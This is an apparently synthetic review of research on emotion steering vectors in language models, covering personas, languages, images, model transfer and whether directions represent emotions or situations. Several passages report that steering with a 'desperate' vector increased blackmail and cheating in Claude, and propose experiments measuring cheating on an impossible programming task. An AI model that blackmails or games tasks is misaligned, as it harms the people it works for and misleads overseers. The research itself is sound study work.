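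The vector could be less powerful when the character is Claude, or Claude could simply start out far less likely to claim an emotion. A simple model separates these possibilities. Write the log-odds of a behaviour under persona *p*, with steering strength α, as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=b_p+s_p\,\alpha$$

where *b* is the persona's starting tendency and *s* is its steerability. Suppose that steering adds 2 to the log-odds for both characters. A character who starts at 0 goes from 50% to 88%, while one who starts at −8 goes from 0.03% to 0.25%. The vector has the same effect on both in log-odds, but anyone reading a few samples would conclude that it works on one and does nothing to the other.

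A persona can change *b*, *s* or both. Only a change in *s* means the direction has a different effect, at least on this scale.

### Before and after assistant training

Claude's character comes partly from training. A model first learns to predict text of all kinds, and post-training then teaches it to write as a particular assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, measured at the colon before the assistant's reply.

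Readings from before and after post-training had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones, such as a message from a user who has cut off friends and family because they think the AI understands them better. So post-training kept much of the pattern but changed it more on challenging prompts. It raised readings for subdued emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered those for outgoing ones such as "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The changes on the two kinds of prompt were closely correlated (*r* = 0.90).

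One simple change would produce this consistency. If post-training added the same vector *d* to the activation at the colon every time, the reading for emotion *e* would change by

$$(h+d)\cdot v_e-h\cdot v_e=d\cdot v_e$$

which doesn't depend on the prompt. The assistant would then have a habitual tone that it brings to every reply. The fit can't be exact, since the changes were somewhat larger on challenging prompts.

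All of this assumes that the directions kept their meaning between the two versions of the model. The researchers used the same vectors for both and say they didn't measure whether the directions had changed. To support the assumption, they cite the sensible pattern of results and earlier observations that Claude's representations were stable across post-training. A more direct check would be to run the stories through the earlier version, compute new directions and measure their cosine similarity to the original ones. Because one version was trained from the other, their activations should be similar enough to compare.

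The two versions also differ less in character than one might expect. The earlier version already describes itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic when asked about being retired. Their preferences among the 64 activities from the preference test were similar, except that the later version ranked misaligned and unsafe activities lower. But the researchers don't report steering the earlier version, so we don't know whether adding the "desperate" direction would have affected both equally.

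### Empathy under different personas

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, looked more closely at how a persona changes a model's activations. They had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, reply to people seeking support online. They scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three parts of empathy: emotional reactions (acknowledging the person's feelings), interpretations (showing an understanding of their situation) and explorations (inviting them to say more).

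For each part, they averaged the activations for 100 human-written replies that showed it, did the same for 100 that didn't, and took the difference. At layer 15, adding each direction raised the intended score in all three models, but other scores changed too. In Mistral, the explorations direction raised explorations by 0.05 and lowered interpretations by 0.11. In Qwen, the emotional-reactions direction raised explorations slightly more than it raised emotional reactions.

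Some of this spillover follows from the geometry, because the interpretations direction has negative cosines with the other two, between −0.25 and −0.53. Competition for space may also contribute, since a reply full of questions has less room for sympathy. Steering toward explorations lowered emotional reactions in every model, even though those two directions are nearly perpendicular.

Ha and colleagues then left steering aside and changed the persona with a short instruction such as "You are a cynical person", using "You are a person" for comparison. In Llama, the cynical persona lowered emotional reactions by 0.55, far more than adding the emotional-reactions vector had raised them (0.08). They measured how much of each persona's average shift in activation, Δ, lay in the space of the three empathy directions. If *P*Δ is the part inside that space,

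$$\text{share}=\frac{|P\Delta|^2}{|\Delta|^2}$$

Averaged over the personas, the three directions captured 2.6% to 3.1% of the shift, depending on the model. That is well above the roughly 0.07% they would capture of a random shift in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but nearly all of the shift lies outside those directions.

If a persona can make a model much less empathetic without moving it far along the empathy directions, measurements along those directions will miss most of what changed. The 3% figure does not quite show this, because a cynical persona also changes vocabulary, humour and opinions, and much of the other 97% may have nothing to do with empathy. The share could also be lower because the directions came from the last token of each reply, while the persona shifts were averaged over the whole reply.

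A comparison with direct steering is more convincing. In Llama and Mistral, steering moved the emotional-reactions score and the reading together, whereas personas often changed the score while barely changing the reading. Across the three models, personas lowered the score by as much as 0.74 but never changed the reading, measured as a cosine, by more than 0.055. In Qwen, the reading responded weakly even to direct steering, so the comparison is weaker evidence there. A good next test would be to remove the part of the persona's shift that lies along the three directions and measure how much of the change in empathy remains.

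Ha and colleagues also added the emotional-reactions vector under three personas that differed in race. Emotional reactions increased under all three, but the gap between "black person" and "person" didn't close. The researchers rightly treat this as a limit on using steering to remove bias. We should also expect it if the vector's effect is stable across personas, because raising every persona's score by the same amount leaves the gaps unchanged.

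These results don't carry over directly to emotion directions. Empathy here is a property of the reply, whereas a "sad" direction comes from characters who are sad. A reply can comfort a grieving user in a calm tone, or earn a high score for explorations by asking a question. The same share could be calculated for emotion directions, but it would need a control for the number of directions, because the 171 emotion directions together would capture about 4% of even a random shift in 4,096 dimensions. That is more than the empathy directions captured of a real shift.

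### Traits a model already has

A vector may also appear to fail because the character already has the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, audited 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They built a vector for each trait by comparing replies written under instructions to show the trait with replies written under instructions not to. An AI judge then scored the steered replies from 0 to 100.

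They called a trait *natural* if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points at the strongest setting. A trait was *steerable* if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. It was *intractable* if it started low and its score barely changed, or if they couldn't build a usable vector for it. Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable and 1 intractable. For gpt-oss-20b, the counts were 29, 18 and 5 in the same order. These exclude "evil", because the model refused to write examples of it.

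Empathy toward a patient was natural in both models. This fits the results of Ha and colleagues, where adding the emotional-reactions vector raised the score by only 0.08 to 0.12, but subtracting it lowered the score by 0.22 to 0.29. Zeng and colleagues only added vectors, so their test can't distinguish a vector that has no effect from one that can't raise an already high score. Subtracting the vectors for natural traits would help tell these cases apart.

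The audit didn't vary the persona, but it suggests how a persona could interfere with steering. An "angry" vector may have little effect on a character who is already furious and a large effect on a polite one, even if the direction represents the same thing in both. A fair comparison has to account for each character's emotional state before steering.

One result from Zeng and colleagues involves a change of character. Because gpt-oss-20b wouldn't write evil examples, they took an "evil" vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and added it to the original. The original then showed the trait too, although it still refused in some of its reasoning. At least one direction therefore had an effect in both versions, despite their different training.

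### One preference vector under several personas

The nearest thing to a full test used a direction for preferences. Without a persona prompt, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, 2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction that predicted which tasks it favoured. They then used the same direction while the model played characters including a mathematician, a strategist who craves power, and an evil character.

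The researchers added the vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. Across six personas, going from the most negative to the most positive setting raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%. The effect was very stable by this measure, since the smallest change for any persona was 81 percentage points. Steering could even make the evil character pick a helpful task.

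The vector's effect looked less stable when the model wrote freely. It seemed to make the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian, but it had no measurable effect on how evil the default assistant was. A plausible explanation is that the direction represents whatever the current character favours. It would then affect choices in the same way for every character, while its effect on conduct would depend on what that character likes.

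The readings support this to some extent. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones with the default assistant, and 1.15 higher with the evil character. The gap did not reverse on a comparison probe that used only the text of the conversation. But the reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only in readings taken after the model's reply. In the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

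Steering also produced no comparable change in Qwen's choices, and Qwen showed essentially no transfer between the default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may represent different characters' preferences in a shared space, while larger models separate them more. If that applies to emotions, results from small models could overstate how well a direction survives a change of persona.

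A persona can also block steering. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a model chose the five statements out of ten that fitted it best, and steering along an extraversion direction changed its choices. Once the system prompt described an extroverted character, no amount of steering had an observable effect. The description may have almost determined the answers, which would mean a very large *b* in the earlier formula. Gilg and colleagues used personas that left more room for choice, and they steered the options themselves, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

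### Crossing an emotion direction with personas

There seems to be no published experiment that adds one emotion vector at the same strength under several personas and compares the model's behaviour. It would not be hard to run. A researcher could compute a "desperate" vector once from the usual stories, then give the same impossible programming task to the default assistant, a cautious auditor, a reckless trader and a cheerful tutor. Each persona would attempt the task with the vector, with no added vector, and with random vectors of the same length.

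As with the two interviewers in the bridge study, the researcher would have to compare the effect of steering on one persona with its effect on the other, which takes more data than measuring one effect. Suppose that steering raises cheating from 22% to 72% for the auditor but only from 22% to 47% for the trader. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researcher would need about 100 runs in each of the four conditions (each persona with and without steering). If the personas cheat at different rates without steering, the researcher should also compare the changes in log-odds at several steering strengths, or adjust the task until the starting rates match.

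To help explain why an effect differs between personas, the researcher could then compute a new "desperate" direction for each persona, from text the model writes in that character, and also steer with that. If the trader's own direction increased cheating and the original one didn't, the model would be representing desperation differently for the trader. If neither increased cheating but both still made the trader sound desperate, the more likely explanation would be that desperation doesn't lead this character to cheat.

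## Do the directions agree across languages, source material and models?

Nearly every direction so far came from English text, usually short stories written by a model. If a model has a single direction for fear, researchers should be able to recover it from Hindi stories or from photographs of frightened faces. Another company's model should at least arrange the emotions in a similar way. Researchers would need to test separately whether steering has the same effect, because steering along one language's direction may move the activation only a short way along another's, as the example in the first section showed.

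Human languages also differ in how they group emotions. In 2019, Joshua Jackson, Kristen Lindquist and colleagues compared emotion words in 2,474 languages from 20 language families. They recorded which emotions share a word, assuming that speakers see such emotions as similar. Persian has a word for both grief and regret, for example, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for both grief and anxiety. These pairings differed a good deal between families, though families from nearby regions had more similar ones. But in every family, valence and arousal were the main dimensions separating emotions. We might therefore expect a model trained on human text to have similar valence and arousal axes in every language, with more variation in where it places particular emotions.

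### Reading emotion in other languages

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, looked for a common structure in Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, three families of small open models. They started with neutral sentences, each synthetically rewritten to express different emotions, and found the axes along which the activations varied most. They then examined eight collections of human writing, including English headlines and Reddit comments, Spanish tweets, Italian YouTube comments, French texts for children, Hindi short stories, and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

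For each emotion, they compared the average activation in a human collection with the average for the synthetic sentences. The cosines averaged between 0.83 and 0.94, and English scored only slightly higher than the other languages. These figures would overstate the agreement if the averages still contained whatever all emotional sentences share. For example, if each average had a shared part of length 3 and an emotion-specific part of length 1, and the specific parts from two languages were perpendicular, the cosine would still be 0.9, even though the two languages agreed on nothing specific to the emotion.

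Linear probes give a clearer test. Reichman and colleagues trained them on activations projected into the synthetic space and tested them on the human texts. Average accuracy was between 0.39 and 0.47, compared with about 0.11 for guessing among nine emotions. In three of the five model versions, accuracy was higher outside English. The worst failures depended on the collection the texts came from rather than their language. On one set of tweets in English and Spanish, four of the five versions scored 0.11 in both languages, while the fifth scored 0.55 and 0.50.

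Their steering experiment didn't use a fixed vector. For each target emotion, they trained a small neural network *f* that takes an activation's position on 40 emotional axes and computes how far to shift it. If the columns of *B* are those axes, the two kinds of steering are

$$\text{fixed vector: } h+\alpha v,\qquad \text{learned module: } h+B\,f(B^{\top}h)$$

The learned shift depends on *h*, so it can differ between texts. The researchers trained the module to make the model name the target emotion when classifying a text, while preserving the rest of the activation's meaning.

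Steering worked well in most languages. It raised the share of texts for which Llama named the target emotion from 9% to 83% in English and from 8% to 84% in other languages. The effect was weaker in Hindi, where the share rose from 7% to 67% in Llama and from 11% to 46% in Ministral, though steering Ministral toward happiness lowered it from 14% to 10%. The weaker Hindi results may be due as much to the stories as to the language, since Llama also reached only 67% on the English Reddit comments.

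These percentages measure which emotion a model assigns to someone else's text. They show that a trained module can push that answer toward "sad" in several languages, but not that one "sad" vector changes behaviour in all of them.

### One sentiment vector in eleven languages

Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues came closer to that test in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), by using fixed vectors and judging what the models wrote. They averaged the activations for very positive words and subtracted the average for very negative ones, which gives a direction for valence, not for a particular emotion. One version used only English words, and another pooled words from 11 languages. They changed only the entries of each activation that best separated positive from negative words, because changing all of them often produced gibberish.

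They steered three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters as the models continued neutral sentences such as "He turned on the computer". A continuation counted as a success if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the prompt's language. The table gives success rates, in percent, for six of the languages.

| Language | Gemma: English words | Gemma: pooled | Llama: English words | Llama: pooled | Qwen: English words | Qwen: pooled |
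|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 | 94.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 44.5 | 45.1 |
| German | 90.7 | 90.5 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 45.4 | 46.1 |
| Chinese | 86.8 | 86.2 | 34.3 | 33.1 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Basque | 54.7 | 60.7 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Hausa | 54.6 | 58.9 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Sundanese | 25.6 | 27.2 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

Pooling improved Gemma's results by 6 points in Basque and 4 in Hausa, but worsened Qwen's by 5 points in Chinese. These differences are small compared with the gaps between languages. In Gemma, the English vector worked almost as well in German as in English, but it worked on only about a quarter of the Sundanese prompts. The pooled list is also not fully independent of English, because its entries are automatic translations that keep the English ratings.

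Steering can have a low success rate even when the vector points the right way. A small model may write poor Sundanese with or without steering, and the AI judge may misread the text. Laurent and colleagues found that Llama's sentiment directions from different languages were closely aligned, yet steering did very little in Javanese and Sundanese. In the first section's terms, recovery of the direction was fairly stable, but its effect was not.

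The same vector can also be a stronger intervention in one language than in another. Laurent and colleagues measured the pooled vector in Gemma as about 2.5 times the typical scale for Javanese. At full strength, it could make the text incoherent in lower-resource languages while still working in others, so they recommend adjusting the strength to each language. They also chose the best-performing layers for each language separately. Their figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how well steering can work in each language, but they don't come from one fixed intervention.

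### Transfer can work in one direction only

Figures of speech should be harder to transfer between languages, because an idiom in one language often makes no sense in another. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, built vectors for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in six languages, then used each vector to steer four models as they wrote in a different language. The share of continuations with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4%, averaged over 408 combinations. It rose significantly in 233 of them and fell significantly in 6.

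To see what transfers, they split each language's vector *v_g* in two. With *m* as the average of the vectors from the other languages, scaled to length 1,

$$v_g=(v_g\cdot m)\,m+r_g$$

The average *m* steered the model at least as well as the language's own vector, while the remainder *r_g* steered it less well and sometimes had no effect. So the part of each vector that steered the model was largely shared across languages. The same split would work for "afraid" directions from several languages, separating fear from the incidental features of each language's stories.

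Transfer between languages was sometimes very lopsided. In Qwen3-8B, vectors from Bengali raised the rate by 18.9 points in other languages, but vectors from other languages lowered it by 0.6 points in Bengali. In Ministral, steering raised the rate in Bengali by 4.4 to 8.7 points. The Bengali examples evidently contained a usable direction, but steering worked poorly when Qwen wrote in Bengali. A researcher who steered only in Bengali would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the vector was faulty.

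A model can also represent a task the same way in two languages without representing any particular emotion along the same direction in both. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested function vectors on the task of naming the emotions in a sentence. These vectors come from the parts of the attention mechanism that carry information about the task a prompt's examples illustrate. Without examples, Qwen3-8B scored 18.4 out of 100 on Chinese sentences. A vector from Chinese examples raised this to 43.5, and one from English examples raised it to 44.2. The vector seems to carry something like "name the emotions here", which transfers very well between languages. This result doesn't show whether the model represents English anger and Chinese anger along the same direction.

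There are some hints that emotion directions aren't tied to English vocabulary. Hollowell found that the "loving" direction in Gemma, computed from English stories, favours both "tenderness" and the Portuguese word for "hearts". Jeong's nine-model study found that emotion steering sometimes made a small model produce words from other languages. The switch could mean that several languages share the direction, or only that strong steering disturbs the model's choice of language.

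None of these experiments adds one emotion vector at a fixed strength and measures a decision in several languages. The persona experiment proposed in the previous section would work here too, with the same impossible programming task in English, Hindi and Turkish, and the vector's strength set relative to the typical activation length in each language. If a "desperate" vector from English stories failed to change behaviour in Hindi, comparing it with one from Hindi stories would help to explain why.

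### From stories to faces

In models that accept pictures, the source material can vary more, from text to images. Bohao Xing and colleagues, in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, computed directions for Ekman's six main emotions from seven sources: three sets of stories by different AI models, two collections of real faces and two sets of AI-generated pictures. They tested three models of about 8 billion parameters and used much the same method for every source, but for pictures they averaged over the picture's tokens instead of a story's.

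Within one model, the text and image directions for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31, which puts them about 72 to 81 degrees apart. These cosines are well above chance, but by the simplest test of stable recovery, the two directions are mostly different.

The emotions might still have the same arrangement in both media. To find out, the researchers used a leave-one-emotion-out test. Imagine two maps of the same six cities, one of them turned at an angle. If we turn it until five of the cities line up, the sixth should line up as well. The researchers did this with emotions, using five pairs of directions to find the best rotation *R* and then checking the sixth:

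$$R_e=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\sum_{f\neq e}\left|v_f^{\text{text}}R-v_f^{\text{image}}\right|^2,\qquad \text{score}_e=\cos\left(v_e^{\text{text}}R_e,\;v_e^{\text{image}}\right)$$

*R* can rotate or reflect all the arrows together, but the condition on it keeps the angles between them fixed. A high score therefore means that fear, for example, has a similar position relative to the other five emotions in stories and in pictures.

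Scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.53 for three of the four image sources. These scores are hard to judge alone because each direction is a difference from the average of all six, so the other five partly determine it. The researchers therefore compared the scores with those from shuffled pairings, and the scores for these three sources were clearly higher in all 27 comparisons. The fourth source, a set of real faces called RAF-DB, scored only 0.08 to 0.21 and was clearly higher in 4 of its 9 comparisons.

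### Why do such different vectors have similar effects?

Xing and colleagues then added the directions to the image tokens while the models looked at faces. In Qwen3-VL, an image-derived vector raised the log-probability of its own emotion by 4.96 on average, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 140, and lowered the log-probabilities of the other emotions. Text-derived vectors had similar effects, even though their cosine similarity to the image-derived ones was low. The effect was fairly specific to emotion. On one set of faces, steering changed the emotion the model named 47% of the time and the gender it named 2% of the time.

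This is less strange than it sounds. Two arrows with a cosine of 0.25 are each only about 38 degrees from the arrow halfway between them. Its cosine with either one is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.25}{2}}\approx 0.79$$

If the later layers respond mainly to movement along that middle arrow, both vectors will work almost equally well, and the parts where they differ may have very little effect.

Xing and colleagues rotated the models' emotion directions into a common frame, averaged them across all models and sources, and used the result to define a small shared space. About 60% of the squared length of a typical emotion vector lay outside this space. But in Qwen3-VL, the part inside steered the model slightly more strongly than the whole vector did, and the part outside had very little effect.

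So two directions with a low cosine may still affect behaviour in similar ways. That similarity may not hold in every task, because these experiments mostly measured how a model interprets a face. Blackmail or cheating might depend on parts of the directions that had little effect here.

### The source matters more than the model

The researchers also compared the relations among the six emotions across models and across sources. For each set of directions, they measured the similarity between the directions in each of the 15 pairs of emotions, then correlated these similarities between sets. The median correlation was 0.95 between models that received the same source, but only 0.66 between sources in the same model.

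RAF-DB accounted for much of the difference. In all three models, its directions placed disgust closer to happiness, and fear closer to anger, than the other sources usually did. Part of what makes a model's fear direction distinctive may therefore come from the photographs or stories used to find it, and another model would show the same quirk given the same material.

Valence was fairly stable across the sources, but the fit with human ratings of arousal varied a lot. Pictures and text each had sources with a good fit and others with a poor one, so the split wasn't between the two media.

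### Valence and arousal in other models

The best-known geometric result is the pair of axes that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell replicated the work in Gemma 2 27B and found nearly the same split. As an unusual baseline, Hollowell also computed directions using only Gemma's word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token before any layer runs.

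| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma's embeddings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first axis | about 27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Variance on the second axis | about 14% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| First axis and human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Second axis and human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Valence replicates well. Arousal appears to match even better, but Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated, because the match depends on using the full list of 171 emotions and late layers. In earlier layers, the correlation between the second axis and arousal ratings changes sign several times, from −0.28 at layer 10 to +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it stabilises only from layer 27 onward. Anyone who steers along an "arousal axis" from a middle layer could therefore be using quite a different axis from the one two-thirds of the way through the model.

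Reichman and colleagues found a similar ranking with a different method. In Llama, their first axis resembled valence, while the one that most resembled arousal came fourth. But in Sun and colleagues' steering experiments, arousal had a steadier effect on refusal than valence did, so a prominent axis in the geometry isn't necessarily the one with the most reliable effect.

### Comparing models, or comparing methods?

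Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, applied the same procedure to twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions from six families, and all read the same short passages about 21 emotional states, including a neutral one. Between five of the families, the lists of pairwise similarities between emotional states correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. Within each of those five families, the base and tuned versions correlated at 0.92 or higher.

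The sixth family, Gemma-3 1B, had correlations of only about 0.20 with every other model. Jeong treats this as a measurement problem. In the base version of Gemma-3 1B, nearly all activations point in almost the same direction, so cosines between them are unreliable. Rescaling the similarities can't fix this because it leaves the correlations unchanged.

Jeong also compared different ways of measuring the same model. Here the agreement was far worse than between different models measured the same way.

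| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stories the model writes instead of passages it reads | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, same protocol | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Details of the story method, such as sampling, layer and token position | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |

These are again correlations between lists of pairwise similarities. A researcher who compared a published result for Mistral with a new one for Llama could find almost no agreement because the two studies recorded activations differently. A surprising match could have a similar cause, since Jeong found that mixing methods and precision could make two sets of directions look more similar than they really were in one model and less similar in another. Hollowell's replication is valuable partly because it copied every step that Sofroniew and colleagues disclosed.

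### What does a shared geometry show?

The embedding baseline suggests that some of the agreement comes from vocabulary. Happy stories use different words from sad ones, and models trained on similar text learn similar relations among those words. Before Gemma has processed a sentence, the directions for "afraid" and "scared" already have a cosine of 0.96, and the first axis partly follows valence. Hollowell notes that researchers had found valence in ordinary word embeddings years earlier, without using a large language model.

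The embeddings are only part of the explanation, because they lack most of the arousal axis and the model has to build it. The readings in the Tylenol test also depended on more than vocabulary. But the fact that two models both place fear near anxiety and far from joy doesn't show that these directions affect either model's behaviour.

Similar geometry can also go with different behaviour. Jeong had independent measurements of each model's compliance. Qwen 2.5 yielded more easily on factual claims but followed procedures inconsistently, while Llama 3.2 did the opposite. Their emotion similarities still had a correlation of 0.81, so the difference in behaviour must come from how each model uses its representations, or from something unrelated to emotion.

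*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) allows a more direct comparison because it repeats both the readings and the preference steering from the Claude study in Llama 3.1 8B. The readings replicated well. The intended emotion stood out in 9 of the 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. Readings also changed as expected in 19 of 24 tests that varied a number, such as the Tylenol dose. For 139 of the 171 emotions, the correlation between the reading on an activity and the model's preference for that activity was above 0.3 or below −0.3.

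The steering results differed between the models. In Claude, the strength of an emotion reading's link with preferences had a correlation of 0.85 with the effect of steering with that emotion's vector. In Llama the correlation was −0.96, and only 3 of the 35 vectors changed preferences in the expected direction. Hong attributes this to the harmful activities on the list. Adding a pleasant emotion's vector made helpful activities somewhat more attractive, but made harmful and unpleasant ones less attractive by a larger amount, which pulled the average down.

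An earlier, smaller version of the experiment on the same model supports this explanation. It left out the harmful activities, and the "grateful" vector raised scores by 0.5 points on average. With the full list, a nearly identical vector (cosine 0.95) lowered them by 4.5. But Claude showed the expected pattern with the same categories of activity, so the mix of activities alone can't explain the difference between the models.

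All of Llama's effects were tiny, however. A "content" vector lowered scores by 4.6 points, enough to cut an even chance of being chosen to about 49.3%, whereas "blissful" raised them by 212 points in Claude. The correlation of −0.96 shows that Llama's small shifts followed a consistent pattern, but it doesn't measure their size. Hong also had to guess some unpublished details and steered at a single layer, while the original experiment may have used several. The safest conclusion is that a model can reproduce Claude's readings and geometry without reproducing the steering effect.

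### Carrying a vector from one model to another

Emotion directions from two models can't be compared directly, so Xing and colleagues first aligned the models using a rotation fitted without those directions. They showed 3,000 ordinary photographs to Ministral and Qwen3-VL and found the rotation that best matched the two models' activations. Applying it to Ministral's emotion directions raised their average cosine similarity with Qwen's from near zero to 0.47. A rotation fitted on neutral faces raised it to 0.70.

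The rotated vectors also worked for steering. Ministral's vectors had essentially no selective effect when the researchers put them into Qwen directly. After rotation, they raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 3.33 with the photographs and 4.11 with the neutral faces, compared with 4.96 for Qwen's own vectors. Vectors averaged over the three original models also worked in two sizes of Gemma-3, which were not part of the average.

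This is better evidence of something shared than matching geometry alone, because it tests an effect. Researchers could follow up Hong's result in the same way, by transferring a "content" vector from one open model to another and steering the same choices in both. If the transferred vector had the same effect as the second model's own vector, but a different effect from the one seen in the first model, the difference would lie in how the two models respond to contentment, not in how they represent it.

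### Is any one vector "the" cause?

Even within one model, as the section on steering vectors noted, quite different vectors can work equally well. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Sohan Venkatesh and Ashish Kurapath prove a version of this. For a small push, the change in a model's output logits is roughly

$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv$$

where the matrix *J* lists how sensitive each logit is to each number in the activation. Suppose there is some vector *v₀* for which *Jv₀* = 0, so that moving along it changes nothing in the output. Then

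$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv$$

and *v* and *v* + *v₀* have exactly the same effect. Any multiple of *v₀* works too, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors, and steering alone can't pick out one of them as the model's real direction for an emotion.

In the first section's example, two perpendicular vectors have the same effect on the score in task A but opposite effects in task B. The sensitivities in task A were 0.6 and 0.2, so adding *v₀* = (−1, 3) changes the score by −0.6 + 0.6 = 0. The original vector *v* = (1, 0) and the new vector *v* + *v₀* = (0, 3) therefore both raise the score by 0.6. In task B, where the sensitivities were −0.3 and 0.7, *v* lowers the score by 0.3, while (0, 3) raises it by 2.1.

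The proof assumes that one *v₀* works for every prompt, but *J* depends on the prompt. A vector that has no effect in one context may have one in another, so fewer vectors remain equivalent as researchers test more contexts. Non-identifiability therefore results partly from testing too few contexts.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments also don't quite show that large parts of activation space are inert. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness in two small models, and classifiers detected little difference in the resulting text. But when they measured the logits directly, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed them a great deal. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9.

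They point out that this is less than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. The distances alone would lead us to expect that. If all vectors have length *L*, the addition moves the activation by *L*, while the replacement moves it by about √2 *L* because the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. The ratio of the first change to the second would therefore be about 0.71 even if every direction were equally influential. In Qwen, the ratios for the five traits were between 0.67 and 0.73. In Llama they were mostly lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, which is some evidence that the added directions matter less there.

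The exact proof therefore applies less widely than it first appears to, but a weaker conclusion still holds. A coarse measure, such as whether text sounds polite or whether a model cheats, can't distinguish between many vectors that differ in their other effects. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) makes a related argument about a vector's sign, meaning whether it helps or hurts. In the paper's geometric model of steering, the sign depends on quantities that the difference between two sets of activations doesn't reveal. A researcher can still find the sign by steering, but would have to check it again in a new context.

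Adding the "desperate" vector increased blackmail in Claude, so the vector can still cause that behaviour even if many other vectors would have done the same. But the experiment doesn't establish that the model relies on this particular vector when nobody is steering it.

Successful steering also doesn't validate the probe, because directions with the same steering effect can give different readings. In task A, steering with (1, 0) or (0, 3) has the same effect, but moving an activation by (2, 0) raises the reading along the first direction by 2 and doesn't change the reading along the second.

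Unlike adding a direction, removing one can provide evidence that a model normally uses it. When Xing and colleagues removed the space spanned by a model's six emotion vectors, its recognition of emotions in faces declined much more than when they removed a random space of the same size. The model must normally use something in the emotion space, but we can't tell from this which of the many vectors in it should be called "afraid".

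## Do the directions stand for emotions, or for situations people describe emotionally?

An emotion direction could also represent a situation rather than the emotion it is named after. Desperate people have usually run out of good options, so a direction computed from stories about them might mostly represent that lack of options. In April 2026 the Cambridge cosmologist Hiranya Peiris argued in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the published evidence fits this possibility about as well as it fits the emotional one.

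Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A system card is a company's published report on how it tested a new model. Anthropic studied several kinds of misbehaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview, using emotion directions for some of them.

### Two hypotheses

The *functional emotions* hypothesis is that the "desperate" direction represents something that works like desperation and pushes the model toward extreme measures. The *situational contexts* hypothesis is that the model represents features of its situation, such as how tight the constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching, and whether the consequences can be undone. The model then continues the way such situations usually continue in human writing. Because people describe these situations in emotional language, an emotion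 probe would detect some of these features.

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that "emotion" is the right name for the vectors. Peiris asks the more practical question of which part of a vector changes the model's behaviour.

Suppose that the unit vector *s* represents being out of options, that cheating depends only on the activation's component along *s*, and that the "desperate" direction *v*, also a unit vector, has a cosine of 0.6 with *s*. Steering with 2*v* moves the activation 1.2 along *s*, which increases cheating, and the rest of *v* has no effect on cheating. In the interventionist sense, *v* causes cheating, but only through its overlap with *s*.

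Now suppose the model is hiding a mistake and represents this along a direction perpendicular to *v*. Moving the activation along that direction doesn't change the reading on *v*. A "desperate" probe would then detect misbehaviour that comes from a lack of options but miss misbehaviour that comes from having something to hide.

### Why labelled stories can't separate them

The original directions came from stories that conveyed emotion partly through the characters' situations. Sofroniew and colleagues told the story writer never to name the emotion, and to convey it through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and "situational context". In one story written for "desperate", a man has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest. In another, the rent check has bounced and the phone company has cut off the phone.

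The design removes some situational content. The stories for every emotion used the same 100 topics, such as a student accused of plagiarism, so the topics cancel out when the researchers subtract the average. But the circumstances that the writer invents to make an emotion believable don't cancel out, because they vary with the emotion. If the desperate stories share a feeling part *f* and a situation part *s*, averaging them gives *f* + *s*. More stories of the same kind would make the estimate of this sum more precise but wouldn't separate *f* from *s*.

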